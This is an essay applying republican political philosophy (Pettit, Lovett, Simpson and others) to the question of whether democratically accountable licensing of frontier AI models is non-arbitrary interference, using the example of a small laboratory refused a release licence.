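# Whether Democratically Accountable AI Licensing Counts as Non-Arbitrary Interference

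## AI licensing and the republican idea of freedom

AI licensing is a legal requirement to get official permission before training, releasing or exporting an AI model. Proposals usually cover frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and supporters want officials to examine these models before they can do damage. Most objections are about results, such as that licensing will be slow, that it will shelter large companies from competition, or that officials will lack the expertise to judge. An objection that does not depend on results comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy (unconnected with the American party) whose adherents think a person is free only if nobody holds unchecked power over them. On that view, a licensing office might take away freedom merely by having the power to refuse, even if it never refuses anyone without good reason.

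### Permission first

Much of the law that governs business is enforced after harm has occurred. A company can sell a product without anyone's permission, and if the product injures someone, a court orders compensation or a regulator imposes a fine. The state has to notice the harm, bring a case and prove it, and if it does nothing, the company carries on.

A licensing law prohibits the release of a model until an official approves it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March. Under a law that relies on fines, it can release the model in April and risk a fine. Under a licensing law it has to apply first, and if the official doesn't answer until October, it can't release the model before then, though nobody has found fault with it. Under some permit laws, an application succeeds automatically if the office hasn't answered within a set number of days, which makes those laws closer to a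 duty to give notice. A court that fines a company is judging harm that has already happened, while a licensing office has only a forecast. Supporters favour licensing for this reason, since a fine comes too late if the harm is large enough.

Governments can require permission at different points in AI development. A training licence comes before the developer has built anything, so officials must judge a plan. A release licence comes once the model exists and officials can test it. An export licence governs whether a model may go to users or buyers abroad. Compute controls restrict who may obtain or use the large quantities of specialised chips that advanced AI requires. An official can refuse a shipment of chips without examining any model, and the refusal can prevent every model the buyer might have trained with them.

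These measures are at different stages in late 2026. Chip controls are the most established. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before shipping the most capable AI chips to China, though it has changed the terms several times. China has something close to a release licence, because companies must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before opening many generative AI services to the public. Controls on model exports have been less stable. A US rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 a US order took two AI models offline. A general duty to get permission before training a frontier model, or before releasing one in the United States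 or Europe, is still a proposal.

### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces most recent English-language work on the subject to a republican revival led by the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. They start from the example of a Roman slave whose kindly master never beats him, never gives him an unwelcome order and lets him spend his days as he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free, at least while his master stays kind. Republicans think this is plainly wrong, because the slave does as he likes only with his master's permission.

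Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes the same point by adapting an image from Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Every door is still open, but people can walk through only because the doorkeeper allows it. An employer who may dismiss staff for any reason has the same kind of power over an employee who wants to speak out about politics, however tolerant the employer is.

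*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Replacement includes attaching a penalty, because speaking out and keeping your job is a different option from speaking out and losing it. By this definition, a licence requirement is a fairly ordinary form of interference. A developer can often still release a model without a licence, but the option of simply releasing it has been replaced with releasing it and facing prosecution. Withholding chips comes closer to removing the option.

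Domination is subjection to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. Pettit writes that a person under such a power can choose freely only "if they have permission to choose as they wish". He is thinking of employers and masters, but a licence is also a form of permission, so republican theory seems at first to count against licensing.

On the republican view, freedom must be robust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as perhaps the central insight of the approach. You must be protected even if others come to want to interfere with you, so being left alone now is not enough. A benevolent slaver's slaves are unfree because he could interfere with them, even if he is unwilling to.

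### Ulysses at the mast

The theory also holds that people can suffer interference and remain free. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tie him tighter. This is clearly interference, since the crew take away the one option he wants at that moment. But they are following his instruction, so he remains free, unlike the slave, who has a master even though no one interferes with him.

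The ropes do not make Ulysses unfree, because they are subject to his own will. They also save his life, and he is presumably glad of them later, but neither fact is why he remains free. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit assumes that a hindrance reduces freedom even if it is morally appropriate and the person welcomes it. A hindrance is exempt if it is subject to the person's own will. A friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink at his request, and who will return the key on the terms they agreed, does not dominate him. If the friend does this uninvited, for the alcoholic's own good, the friend dominates him even if he is later grateful.

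The crew could also have become the captain's masters. Suppose they had liked having him tied up and had decided, once past the island, to leave him there. If nothing could stop them, he would have given them power over him without any control over how they used it. A legislature that sets up a licensing office and then loses control of what it does would be in much the same position, and so would the public that elected the legislature.

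### Republican writing on AI

Republican theorists have written a good deal about AI, nearly all of it about the power of companies. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) examines digital advertising and social media algorithms. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window in case targeted advertisements give the surprise away. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he changes his behaviour to suit a system he has no control over. Hamilton accepts that recent research has dispelled some fears about what social media algorithms do to people, but he thinks the algorithms still compromise republican liberty because the companies have the power to shape what users think and answer to no one for it.

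In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on online platforms and particular relationships. Maas argues that every citizen of a digital society suffers domination, because people increasingly depend on AI systems for their basic liberties and ineffective regulation means that nobody can hold those systems to account. Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach to policy. If Maas is right, republicans have a reason to want stronger regulation of AI, and licensing is one form it could take.

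Hamilton's survey of the field does not cover licensing. He discusses work on data privacy, on interfaces designed to nudge their users, on Jamie Susskind's idea of a digital republic, and on a proposal by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated decisions might reduce domination by taking discretion away from officials. He recommends more user control and political institutions, some of them supranational, that can hold developers to account. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) sets out a full programme for governing the technology, with 17 recommendations, but bases it on a theory it calls power-sharing liberalism. Pettit's own examples in the two recent papers are husbands, employers and states. The republican case against AI licensing therefore has to be built from the general theory, which is not difficult. Hamilton already argues that the power of social media companies is objectionable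 whatever they do with it, and the same complaint can be made about a government licensing office.

### The objection in steps

1. A licensing authority has the power to stop people, at will, from training, releasing or exporting an AI model.
2. Being subject to another's power to interfere at will is domination, even if the other uses the power well or never uses it.
3. Therefore AI licensing dominates the people subject to it.

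This objection is outcome-independent, meaning it holds even if officials would use the power well. It would apply to an office with excellent staff that approved every safe model within a week and rejected only those that would have caused a disaster, just as it applies to the master who has been kind for thirty years. For the same reason, evidence that licensing works well for aviation or medicines does not answer it.

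Someone who rejects the republican account of freedom will stop at the second step. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, explain the slave's unfreedom by the high probability that his master would interfere if he stopped being subservient. If probability is what counts, a licensing office that rarely refuses anyone takes away fairly little freedom. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, thinks Carter and Kramer concede too much to Pettit by granting that a slave could escape actual interference. The walls of a cell interfere with a prisoner even while he sits quietly, and a law that forbids something likewise interferes with everyone it covers before the police arrest anybody. On this view, every master interferes with his slaves.

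On Goldwater's account, a licensing law would interfere with every developer from the day it came into force. But Goldwater adds that a law can increase freedom on balance by protecting people against greater interference. The objection to licensing then depends on how much interference it imposes and how much it prevents. Those are questions about outcomes, so the objection keeps its distinctive force only for someone who accepts the republican second step.

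Even then, the conclusion may be less alarming than it sounds. Pettit treats the domination of a choice as perhaps always bad to some degree, but as clearly objectionable only where it affects a person's basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for flourishing in their society, such as communicating, entering contracts or managing their own affairs. It is far from obvious that training a frontier model in a large data centre is one of these liberties. Companies are also not natural persons, and Pettit is content to assume that dominating a group matters because of what it does to the individuals in it. A licence that binds a few very large developers would be less objectionable than one that binds a graduate student who wants to publish a small model, or one that lets officials cut off a service that thousands of people rely on for their work.

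### What "at will" has to mean

The republican reply concerns the words "at will" in the objection's first step. Everyone agrees that a licensing authority can stop people, since that is its purpose, but it is an open question whether it can do so at will.

Republicans do not accept that every power to refuse a permit is a power to interfere at will, since driving tests, building permits and drug approvals would then all dominate the people who need them, and so, probably, would the state as a whole. They think people need a state to protect them from private masters, and that the state must then be kept from becoming a master itself. For Pettit, this requires government to operate on terms that the people as a whole set and enforce. That condition puts a whole society in Ulysses's position, with the large difference that he gave orders about himself, while a company refused a licence may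 not have wanted a licensing law at all.

A defender of licensing cannot show that it is non-arbitrary by promising good decisions. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. In the first phrase, "arbitrary" is descriptive and means something like "unchecked", while in the second it presumably criticizes how someone uses the power. A licensing office may base every refusal on sound science and still hold an arbitrary power, if only its own conscientiousness keeps it to the science. Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled", which avoids some of the confusion between these two senses.

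Licensing raises a worry about domination that a general prohibition does not. Pettit thinks a state would dominate its citizens if, among other things, it had a discriminatory power to deal with any individual as it likes, without treating like cases alike. A statute that bans a practice applies to everyone at once, but a licensing office decides one application at a time, and can approve one company's model while holding back a rival's that is no more dangerous. The worry arises even if the office never does this, as long as it could and nobody would be in a position to stop it. Laws that rely on fines raise a version of the same worry, since prosecutors choose their cases, but a prosecutor has to win in court before the company pays.

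The power to interfere "at will" also comes in degrees. Pettit makes the extent of domination depend partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to interfere. An official who must apply published criteria, and who risks reversal for misapplying them, is less free to refuse a license than one who never has to explain a refusal, so a developer applying to the first official is less dominated. The first step of the argument may therefore be true of one licensing system and false, or mostly false, of another with the same formal powers. Republicans disagree about how much control is needed to make it false and what form that control must take.

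## Rival tests for non-arbitrary interference

Suppose a laboratory with six employees applies for a licence to release a model it has built. The agency refuses because the laboratory has not run the required safety tests, which cost four million dollars, more than the laboratory can afford. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, republican theorists would want to know who wrote the testing rule and who, if anyone, could overturn the refusal. They disagree about which answers would make the refusal non-arbitrary.

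Pettit has proposed two tests, fifteen years apart. The political theorist Frank Lovett has proposed another, under which interference is non-arbitrary if rules that everyone knows effectively constrain the agency. Other philosophers base their tests on what is really good for people, or on how it would be wrong to treat them. Samuel Arnold and John Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, compared Lovett's test with Pettit's two and concluded that Pettit "got it right the first time".

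### Tracking interests and ideas

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called interference non-arbitrary insofar as it is "forced to track the interests and ideas" of whoever suffers it. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains why "forced" matters. If a friend holds the key to an alcoholic's drinks cupboard, the friend's reason for refusing to return it must be the alcoholic's instructions. It isn't enough that the friend happens to want the same thing. Similarly, a public-spirited director isn't enough to make an agency's interference non-arbitrary.

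Erin Kelly's *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* explains that Pettit used "interests" to mean only those that people share with one another, according to their own judgments. Moen describes them as interests that citizens would not be ashamed to admit publicly, since having them is consistent with respecting everyone else's freedom and equality. The laboratory's wish to beat its competitors to market is not one of these, so the agency need not track it. But the laboratory's staff share everyone else's interest in working hospital computers and in an agency that treats small applicants as fairly as large ones.

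The agency must also track people's "ideas", so it can't simply decide for them what these interests require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pettit's view that we can know whether power is arbitrary only through public discussion, in which people speak for themselves and their groups. An outside expert could not settle the question by working out whether the refusal was good for everyone. Pettit therefore spent much of the book on the institutions that would let people find out and object.

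His first set of conditions concerns the constitution. There should be an "empire of law", in which laws are general and public and officials act under them rather than deciding each case as they see fit. Power should be dispersed, so that the people who write the law do not also apply it and judge disputes about it. The most important laws should be hard for a majority to change. An agency that wrote the testing rule, applied it to a laboratory and then heard the laboratory's appeal would breach the second condition, even if it acted honestly at each stage. The third condition would matter if voters, frightened by an accident at a large company, wanted to close every small laboratory.

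Even under a good constitution, officials have choices to make, and Pettit thought people must be able to contest those choices, which means challenging them before a body that must answer and can change them. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains why Pettit thinks elections are not enough. Elections push lawmakers towards common interests, but a majority can also use them to dominate a minority, so citizens need ways to challenge even decisions that most people support. On this view, the laboratory must be able to challenge the testing rule effectively but need not have consented to it.

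Pettit set three conditions for effective contestation. First, decisions must come out of debate. If the agency gives reasons, the laboratory can argue that they are bad ones, for instance because a cheaper test would find the same dangers. If the agency bargained with the largest companies to set the rule, the laboratory has no argument to answer, and with six employees it has nothing to bargain with. Second, contestation must be inclusive, so the laboratory needs a way to complain that it can use. A right of appeal that costs half a million dollars in legal fees would be of little use to it. Third, the system must be responsive, so somebody must give the complaint a proper hearing and be able to act on it. Pettit did not insist on a public hearing, since he thought popular debate was sometimes the worst place to get a fair decision. A tribunal or a parliamentary committee might be better.

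A critic could say that the 1997 test is too easy for a benevolent body of experts to pass. Suppose unelected scientists write the testing rule under a charter that requires them to serve the public, and a national academy of scientists reverses any refusal that departs from the charter. The academy forces the agency to track people's interests, so the agency seems to satisfy Pettit's definition even though the public has no say over the academy.

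Pettit could reply, drawing on the rest of the book, that an academy listening only to scientists is not inclusive, and that it tracks the public's interests but not the public's ideas about them. This reply works, but Pettit would be conceding that the academy is ruled out because ordinary people can't challenge it, and the definition leaves that requirement largely implicit. Pettit's later test makes control by the people affected central.

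### Popular control and tough luck

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that a coercive state does not dominate its citizens insofar as they have an equally shared form of control over those in power. In the chapter *Democratic control*, he says that people have this control only if their influence on government is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious".

Influence is individualised when each citizen has an equal share of it. If officials listen only to the largest AI companies, government isn't under popular control. Whether an equal share among millions of people amounts to control at all is a separate dispute. Influence is unconditioned when it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. An agency that reads complaints only because its current director believes in doing so would not meet this condition. Influence is efficacious when it is strong enough to make a real difference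 to what government does.

Citizens must also push government in a direction they find acceptable. Pettit applies this requirement only to people who are prepared to live on equal terms with others, so the laboratory could not object to being denied a special exemption.

Because it is hard to tell how much influence is enough, Pettit offers the "tough luck" test as a guide. When a decision goes against someone, they should be able to attribute it to bad luck and have no reason to see a hostile will behind it. *Democracy what why how* (2025), a lecture handout, states more exactly that losers have no reason for resentment if the system forces the government to register and balance rival claims, including theirs, in every decision. The test also allows officials some discretion, provided that the right constraints apply to them and citizens would resist if officials ignored those constraints.

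Suppose lawmakers heard from small laboratories before passing the testing rule. They considered cheaper tests and public money for developers who couldn't pay, but rejected both because a small laboratory can also release a dangerous model. The six employees may think this was a mistake. But the lawmakers weighed their claim along with everyone else's, and the agency would have refused a large company that skipped the tests, so the refusal is tough luck. Now suppose no legislator considered that a developer might not have four million dollars. Nobody was hostile to small laboratories, but the handout counts an indifferent will as well as a hostile one, and the laboratory would have good reason to resent the rule.

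A loss counts as bad luck in this test only if it came from a system that had already given the loser's claims their due weight. Chance alone is not enough, because people enslaved by a state lottery would be unlucky in the ordinary sense and would still be slaves. The test also becomes harder to pass when the same people keep losing. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes what Pettit calls the problem of the "sticky minority", a group that the majority consistently outvotes. Danaher's example is a religious or ethnic minority. Small laboratories are not much like that, but if every round of rule-making went against them, they could reasonably stop attributing their losses to bad luck.

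A state might also escape the charge of domination because it had no choice. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues that a state does not impose its own will on its members merely by continuing to exist, since it has no acceptable alternative. A licensing agency could hardly make the same argument. Many countries have no general licensing of AI models, so a legislature that introduces it is choosing to do so and needs popular control to show that the choice isn't simply its own will.

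One of several objections to the 2012 test comes from Arnold and Harris, who doubt that anyone's influence is ever unconditioned. Pettit's examples are a neighbour who returns the key to the drinks cupboard because he values the relationship, and a government that responds to its citizens because it fears revolt. But the neighbour might not care about the relationship, and the government might think its citizens too timid to revolt. In both cases, control depends on what the party supposedly under control cares about or believes.

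Pettit could say that fear of revolt is still better than kindness, because it gives officials a reason to behave that doesn't depend on their being good people. That seems right, but it makes the test depend on citizens who would resist. Moen thinks this is a real drawback, because a state that wants such citizens has to encourage a politically engaged way of life that not everyone shares. Depending on resistance is also awkward for AI licensing, because few people would protest over a refused release licence. The laboratory would have to rely on a general public habit of resisting officials who break the rules.

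Arnold and Harris also ask why control should matter if the laws are good. They discuss someone who might move to Sweden. A defender of control can say that this person has a say in the laws at home but would depend on the goodness of politicians in Sweden. Arnold and Harris reply that if Swedish law appropriately tracks the newcomer's interests, it already forbids officials to interfere arbitrarily, so the newcomer needn't rely on anyone's generosity. This is a good reply about officials, but it is less convincing about lawmakers, who could change the law next year. Arnold and Harris might answer that a law doesn't "appropriately" track people's interests if lawmakers can drop it so easily, but then they would have to explain what stops the lawmakers, and voters are the obvious candidates.

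David Dyzenhaus (2013), in *Critical notice of On the people's terms*, argues that Pettit is caught between a version of negative liberty, Berlin's freedom as non-interference, and positive liberty, on which people are free because they govern themselves. Dyzenhaus thinks Pettit needs positive liberty to explain why democratic decisions are legitimate, although he is committed to rejecting it. Pettit could answer that he values a share in government for the protection it gives, as Ulysses's instructions protected him from his crew. On that answer, voting matters to the laboratory's staff because, together with the other parts of popular control, it stops the agency and the legislature from being their masters, not because the act of voting makes them free.

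### Rules that everyone knows

Lovett's *What counts as arbitrary power?* departs from the mainstream republican conception of arbitrariness and defends a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls proceduralism. On this view, power dominates unless "effective rules, procedures, or goals" reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The constraint does not have to be democratic. Lovett thinks democracy may turn out to be the best way to reduce domination, but he wants to establish this by argument and evidence rather than by definition.

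The test has advantages for a laboratory applying for a license. The laboratory can find out what the agency requires before spending any money, predict and avoid a refusal, and know that the agency would treat the next applicant the same way. Because Lovett mentions goals as well as rules, an agency might also pass with a standard such as "prevent attacks on hospitals", as long as everyone knew the goal and something effectively held officials to it.

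Rules that favour the powerful would also pass Lovett's test, as his own example shows. One group has most of the power and uses it as it likes. The other groups can't challenge this, so they ask only that the powerful group's privileges be written down and that independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. He was even willing to say that Jim Crow (racial segregation in the American South) and South African apartheid might have ceased to be systems of domination if they had strictly followed explicit rules, though they would still have been oppressive.

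For AI licensing, the equivalent is a testing rule that the three largest companies write and the government adopts by decree. The companies might set the price of the tests at four million dollars because they can afford it and small competitors can't. An independent court ensures that the agency applies the rule exactly as written. Lovett's test would count the agency's refusal to license the laboratory as non-arbitrary, although the laboratory objects to the rule itself.

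In Lovett's defence, republicans can recognise political evils other than domination. He could say that the companies' rule is unfair or economically harmful, and that the law should change for those reasons. Arnold and Harris find this unsatisfying, and ask whether Lovett would really say that a constraint reading "expel minority students" removes domination. Most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so saying this would praise the constraint highly. The objection has less force against a theorist who gives non-domination a smaller role, but it does mean that calling a licensing agency "non-dominating" in Lovett's sense would not be much of a recommendation.

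On a more sympathetic view of rules, even a terrible one can reduce one person's power over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who could harass another in any way at all, until a well-enforced rule allows him to put his victim in the stocks but not to whip him. The harasser no longer decides entirely for himself what to do, so his victim is a little less at his mercy. In later work, Lovett says that any sort of public constraint on one person's ability to frustrate another's choices might help in this way. So the court has reduced the agency official's power over the laboratory, but not the power of the three companies, which made the rule among themselves and could presumably change it the same way. Pettit's tests are better at detecting that kind of power. According to Moen, Pettit gave up the word "arbitrary" partly because people associate it with breaking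 established rules, and established rules can themselves conflict with the interests of the people subject to them.

### Appeals to what is really good or wrong

Moralised tests require us to settle some question about right and wrong, or about what is good for people, before we can identify domination. In a simple version, someone dominates you if they can wrong you with impunity. Cécile Laborde's version depends on the interests people have reason to value, which may not be the ones they actually value. This helps with brainwashing, a difficult case for Pettit's early test, because people brainwashed by their rulers may sincerely avow interests that suit those rulers.

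Arnold and Harris want interference to track what is good for everyone as citizens. They present this as Pettit's own early view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes their account as moralised. Pettit relied on interests people avow or are ready to avow, not on an independent idea of what is objectively good, and in his 2024 chapter he still insists that his conception of freedom is not moralised. Some critics disagree, arguing that citizens of a large state can't literally control it and so must settle for a fair share of control, and that fairness is a moral idea. This dispute bears on whether arbitrariness is a matter of fact at all.

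The main difficulty with moralised tests is that we can't apply them without a theory of justice. If the laboratory's staff have a right to publish what they have made, and the public has no right to protection from untested models, the refusal wrongs the staff, and an agency that can do this with impunity dominates them. If the public has such a right and the staff don't, the refusal doesn't wrong the staff, and the agency's power to refuse doesn't dominate them. But people who already agreed about these rights would hardly need a theory of domination to decide whether to support licensing.

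Lovett makes a related objection to Arnold and Harris. He thinks that if we can work out what the common good is, a concern with domination may collapse into a concern with the common good. And if people disagree about what it is, as they nearly always do, those who lose the argument will experience the result as somebody else's will. The first half of the objection has a fairly good answer, which is that knowing what the common good requires doesn't guarantee that officials will do it, so we still need a theory of whether anything forces them to. The second half is harder to answer, particularly for AI, where people who have studied the subject for years disagree about how dangerous the models are.

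Victoria Costa suggests relying only on what common sense regards as prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless specially justified. This would make moral agreement easier to reach, although theorists in the Marxist tradition would reply that common sense may itself be a product of domination. Her proposal probably works better for employers and husbands than for AI licensing, because people widely agree about a man who locks his wife in the house, but not yet about a government that won't let six people release a model without a four-million-dollar test.

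Some moralised tests might also be lenient. Ian Shapiro leaves most judgments to local custom unless the custom dramatically undercuts people's interests, which he measures by what they need to live as normal adults in a democracy. The laboratory's employees can live as normal adults without releasing a model, so on a test like his, even refusing a licence without explanation or appeal might not count as domination.

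### One refusal under five systems

The table applies the tests to five versions of the laboratory's case, all with the same six employees, missing tests and refusal. None of these philosophers devised a test with AI licences in mind, so the verdicts are extensions of what they wrote. The moralised test in the last column is Arnold and Harris's.

| Who wrote the testing rule | Who can overturn the refusal | Pettit 1997 | Pettit 2012 | Lovett | Arnold and Harris |
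|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; officials decide each case as they like | Nobody | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| The three largest companies, by government decree | An independent court, if the agency misapplies the rule | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Non-arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Unelected scientists, under a published charter to serve the public | An academy of scientists that reliably enforces the charter | Passes the definition but fails the conditions for contestation | Arbitrary | Non-arbitrary | Non-arbitrary |
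| An elected legislature | A minister, who need not give reasons | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| An elected legislature that heard from small laboratories | A tribunal that can hear challenges to the refusal and to the rule | Non-arbitrary | Non-arbitrary | Non-arbitrary | Non-arbitrary, if the system reliably serves the common good |

The refusal in the fourth row is arbitrary even though an elected legislature wrote the rule, because a minister can waive the rule without giving reasons. The minister could rescue a friend's laboratory and let this one close. The six employees can't tell whether they lost because of the rule or because of the minister, so they can't put the refusal down to tough luck. Lovett's test gives the same result, because no known rule constrains the waiver.

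Pettit's two tests give nearly the same results in these cases, provided that the 1997 definition includes its conditions for contestation. The serious disagreements are over the companies and the scientists. On the companies, Pettit's argument is stronger than Lovett's. A small laboratory that loses out under a rule its competitors wrote is under their power, and a court that enforces the rule accurately makes that power more reliable.

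The scientists are a closer case. They have no competitors to exclude, and the public might well be safer if the academy had the last word. Someone who wants licensing mainly for protection could reasonably prefer that system to the legislature's. But a good system can still dominate the people subject to it. If the scientists and the academy came to care about something other than the public, such as their own research funding, the public could not hold them to the charter. Republicans who object to the kindly master for this reason ought to object here too.

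The result in the fifth row depends on which objections the tribunal can consider. Many appeal bodies would check only whether the agency had followed the rule, and it had, because the laboratory didn't run the tests. But the laboratory's objection is that the tests cost four million dollars and a cheaper set would do. If the tribunal can't consider that, the laboratory must take its objection to the legislature, where six people have very few votes. Their claim would pass Pettit's tests only if the legislature or some other body had to consider it.

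## Whose control counts, and whether one share is enough

Ulysses controlled his crew because the order was his own. The six employees of the small laboratory have no such control over the agency that refused them a license. In a country with fifty million voters, the other voters could firmly control the agency for decades without it ever doing what the laboratory wanted. Pettit's later test requires citizens to share control equally. A critic can accept that a country has such a system and still point out that the people refused a license do not, in any useful sense, control that decision.

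### One vote in fifty million

The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes this complaint in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks the state's power over a citizen would stop being alien only if its orders became "commands that you give yourself", a phrase Pettit quotes from the book, and he doubts that this could happen. In an earlier paper, Kolodny gave a more arithmetical reason, that an equal share in a collective decision may be too small to count as control. Simpson endorses this argument in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). One vote in fifty million almost never changes who wins an election, and the laboratory gains no control from everyone else's vote being just as weak.

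Simpson adds the case of a gang that attacks one of its own members. The victim may have had as much influence over the gang as any other member, but he plainly doesn't control the attack. In a real democracy, shares of influence may not be equal. Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, argues that Pettit overlooks how much more influence a legislator has than a voter, and recommends giving ordinary citizens more direct ways to check legislators. That would narrow the gap, but each voter would still share control with fifty million others.

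In his 2026 paper, Pettit accepts that no citizen can turn the state's commands into her own, since citizens disagree about what the state should command. He asks instead that citizens together constrain the state, and that the constraint protect each of them well enough that anyone who loses can put the loss down to tough luck. His example is a decision to build a prison near someone's home. The resident's share of influence does not let her stop the prison, and Pettit doesn't claim that it should.

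This addresses the smallness of each share, but it requires the laboratory to rely on a system that it controls only jointly with everyone else. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, note that republicans disagree about whether this is enough. Some require the person at risk to exercise the control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with that person, or by well-designed laws. The tiny-share objection defeats the stricter requirement but does little to weaken the looser one. For example, a gang would be much safer to belong to if it had a rule against attacking members and someone outside the gang to enforce it, even though each member's influence would be no larger.

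An equal share still matters on the looser version. If the other voters could strike the six employees off the electoral roll, the laws that protect them would be a favour, lasting only as long as the others wished.

### The people as master

Simpson has a more ambitious objection, which applies even if the public controls the state perfectly. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Anyone with the power to interfere with you dominates you, unless something other than their own will controls that power. Kindness and moral conviction do not count.
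2. The state has this power, so something outside the state must control it.
3. Only the people can do this, by voting, by protesting and, as a last resort, by revolution.
4. The people have this power only together, since no citizen could overthrow a government alone.
5. People who could act together against a government could also act together against a single person.
6. Nothing outside the people controls them.
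7. Therefore the people dominate every individual.

Simpson supports the fourth step with an example in which holidaymakers see a swimmer in trouble. None of them can reach the swimmer alone, but together they could by forming a human chain. If someone shouts "Can we save him?", the right answer is yes, even before anyone has linked arms. So a group can have a power that none of its members has, and can have it before it organises.

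For the fifth step, Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two could overpower him together, but none could alone. In his view, they dominate the slave because only their good intentions protect him. Simpson makes the same point with a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. The villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, and the Dalit no longer thinks about being attacked. But the villagers could change their minds, as the kindly master could.

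A republican might reply that people who merely could act together have no real power yet. Simpson answers that the public would then have no real power over the government either, and the state would dominate everyone. Simpson therefore concludes that freedom as non-domination is impossible whether or not the potential to act together counts as power.

If Simpson is right, democratic control cannot make AI licensing non-dominating. But people in a country without licensing would also dominate one another, so the objection would not count against licensing in particular. Simpson concludes that freedom must sometimes rest on other people's civic virtue. If we accept that, we lose the main reason for thinking that a conscientious licensing official is as bad as a kindly master.

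### What it takes to act together

Lovett and Pettit accept most of Simpson's steps and reject the fifth. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully if they worked together. Lovett and Pettit say that even if two particular neighbours would both like to, they can't do it unless each knows that the other is willing and both know of some obvious way to go about it, such as a place to meet. Asking around is dangerous, since most neighbours would be horrified. Until the pair meet these conditions, they don't dominate her, though they might later.

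A Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century was in a different position. The white customers all knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would help throw him out. They dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

Like the café's customers, citizens who control a government do so together. In ordinary times they campaign, vote and go to court. Against a government that breaks the rules, they have power if everyone knows that a protester would find support. Lovett and Pettit admit that this fails where the authorities frighten people or where people are too indifferent to politics to join in.

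The reply works for the jogger but less well for the slave with three masters. Lovett and Pettit have to say that if the masters have never discussed the matter, they do not dominate him, though he may have good reason to fear that they soon will. But a slave whose masters could attack him after one conversation is hardly freer than a slave with one master. A rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019), appeared in the same journal later that year.

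Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, have a better way to draw the line. They begin with a two-player game, and the players could be a licensing official and a laboratory. The official decides whether to block a release, and the laboratory then decides whether to go ahead. For the laboratory, an unobstructed release is worth 2, not releasing is worth 1, and releasing in defiance of a block is worth 0, so it releases only if the official doesn't block. Let *v* be how much the official values stopping the release, and *c* the burden on the official of blocking it. Blocking is worth *v* − *c* to the official and leaving the laboratory alone is worth 0, so the official blocks whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

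A kind official has a low *v*, but that does not reassure a republican, who cares how high *v* would have to be before the official blocked the release. In Ingham and Lovett's example, a man could lock his housemate indoors but would go to prison for years if he did. Only a deranged person would do it given that penalty, and they think we can usually ignore the mere possibility that he is deranged. Penalties for officials who abuse their powers protect a laboratory in the same way, by raising *c*.

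For groups, Ingham and Lovett add the condition that the members would actually coordinate if each cared enough about the result. Often they wouldn't. Suppose two thousand people want the laboratory closed, and could close it by blocking its entrance every day for a month. One more person at the door makes almost no difference, so even someone who cares a great deal has a reason to stay home and leave it to the others. Three masters in one house don't have this problem, so on this test they probably do dominate their slave, while the jogger's neighbours don't dominate her. That matches what most people would say about the two cases, and it makes Simpson's fifth step false as a general claim.

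But the same difficulty weakens public control of a licensing office. Millions of people each have a small interest in how it treats applicants, so each has a reason to leave the monitoring to others. The three largest AI companies have a large interest and could easily agree on a strategy. Ingham and Lovett claim only that the public can control some officials. They suggest that legal constraints or other kinds of oversight may work better for others, such as judges, prosecutors and central bankers. Licensing officials belong in this second group because they decide individual cases.

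### Plans for checking the state

Pettit's 2026 paper answers Simpson and Kolodny by distinguishing two kinds of group. One kind, like a local council, can make a new plan for whatever danger turns up. The other, like the lifeguards the council hires, has ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifeguards. The people have procedures for electing representatives, challenging officials and sometimes changing the constitution, but no procedure for picking on one citizen.

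Kolodny objects that if the people wanted to harm someone, they could stop checking the state and let it do the harm for them. Pettit replies that a group can have a plan for checking the state without having a plan to stop. Drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no way of agreeing to abandon the rules, let alone to attack cyclists.

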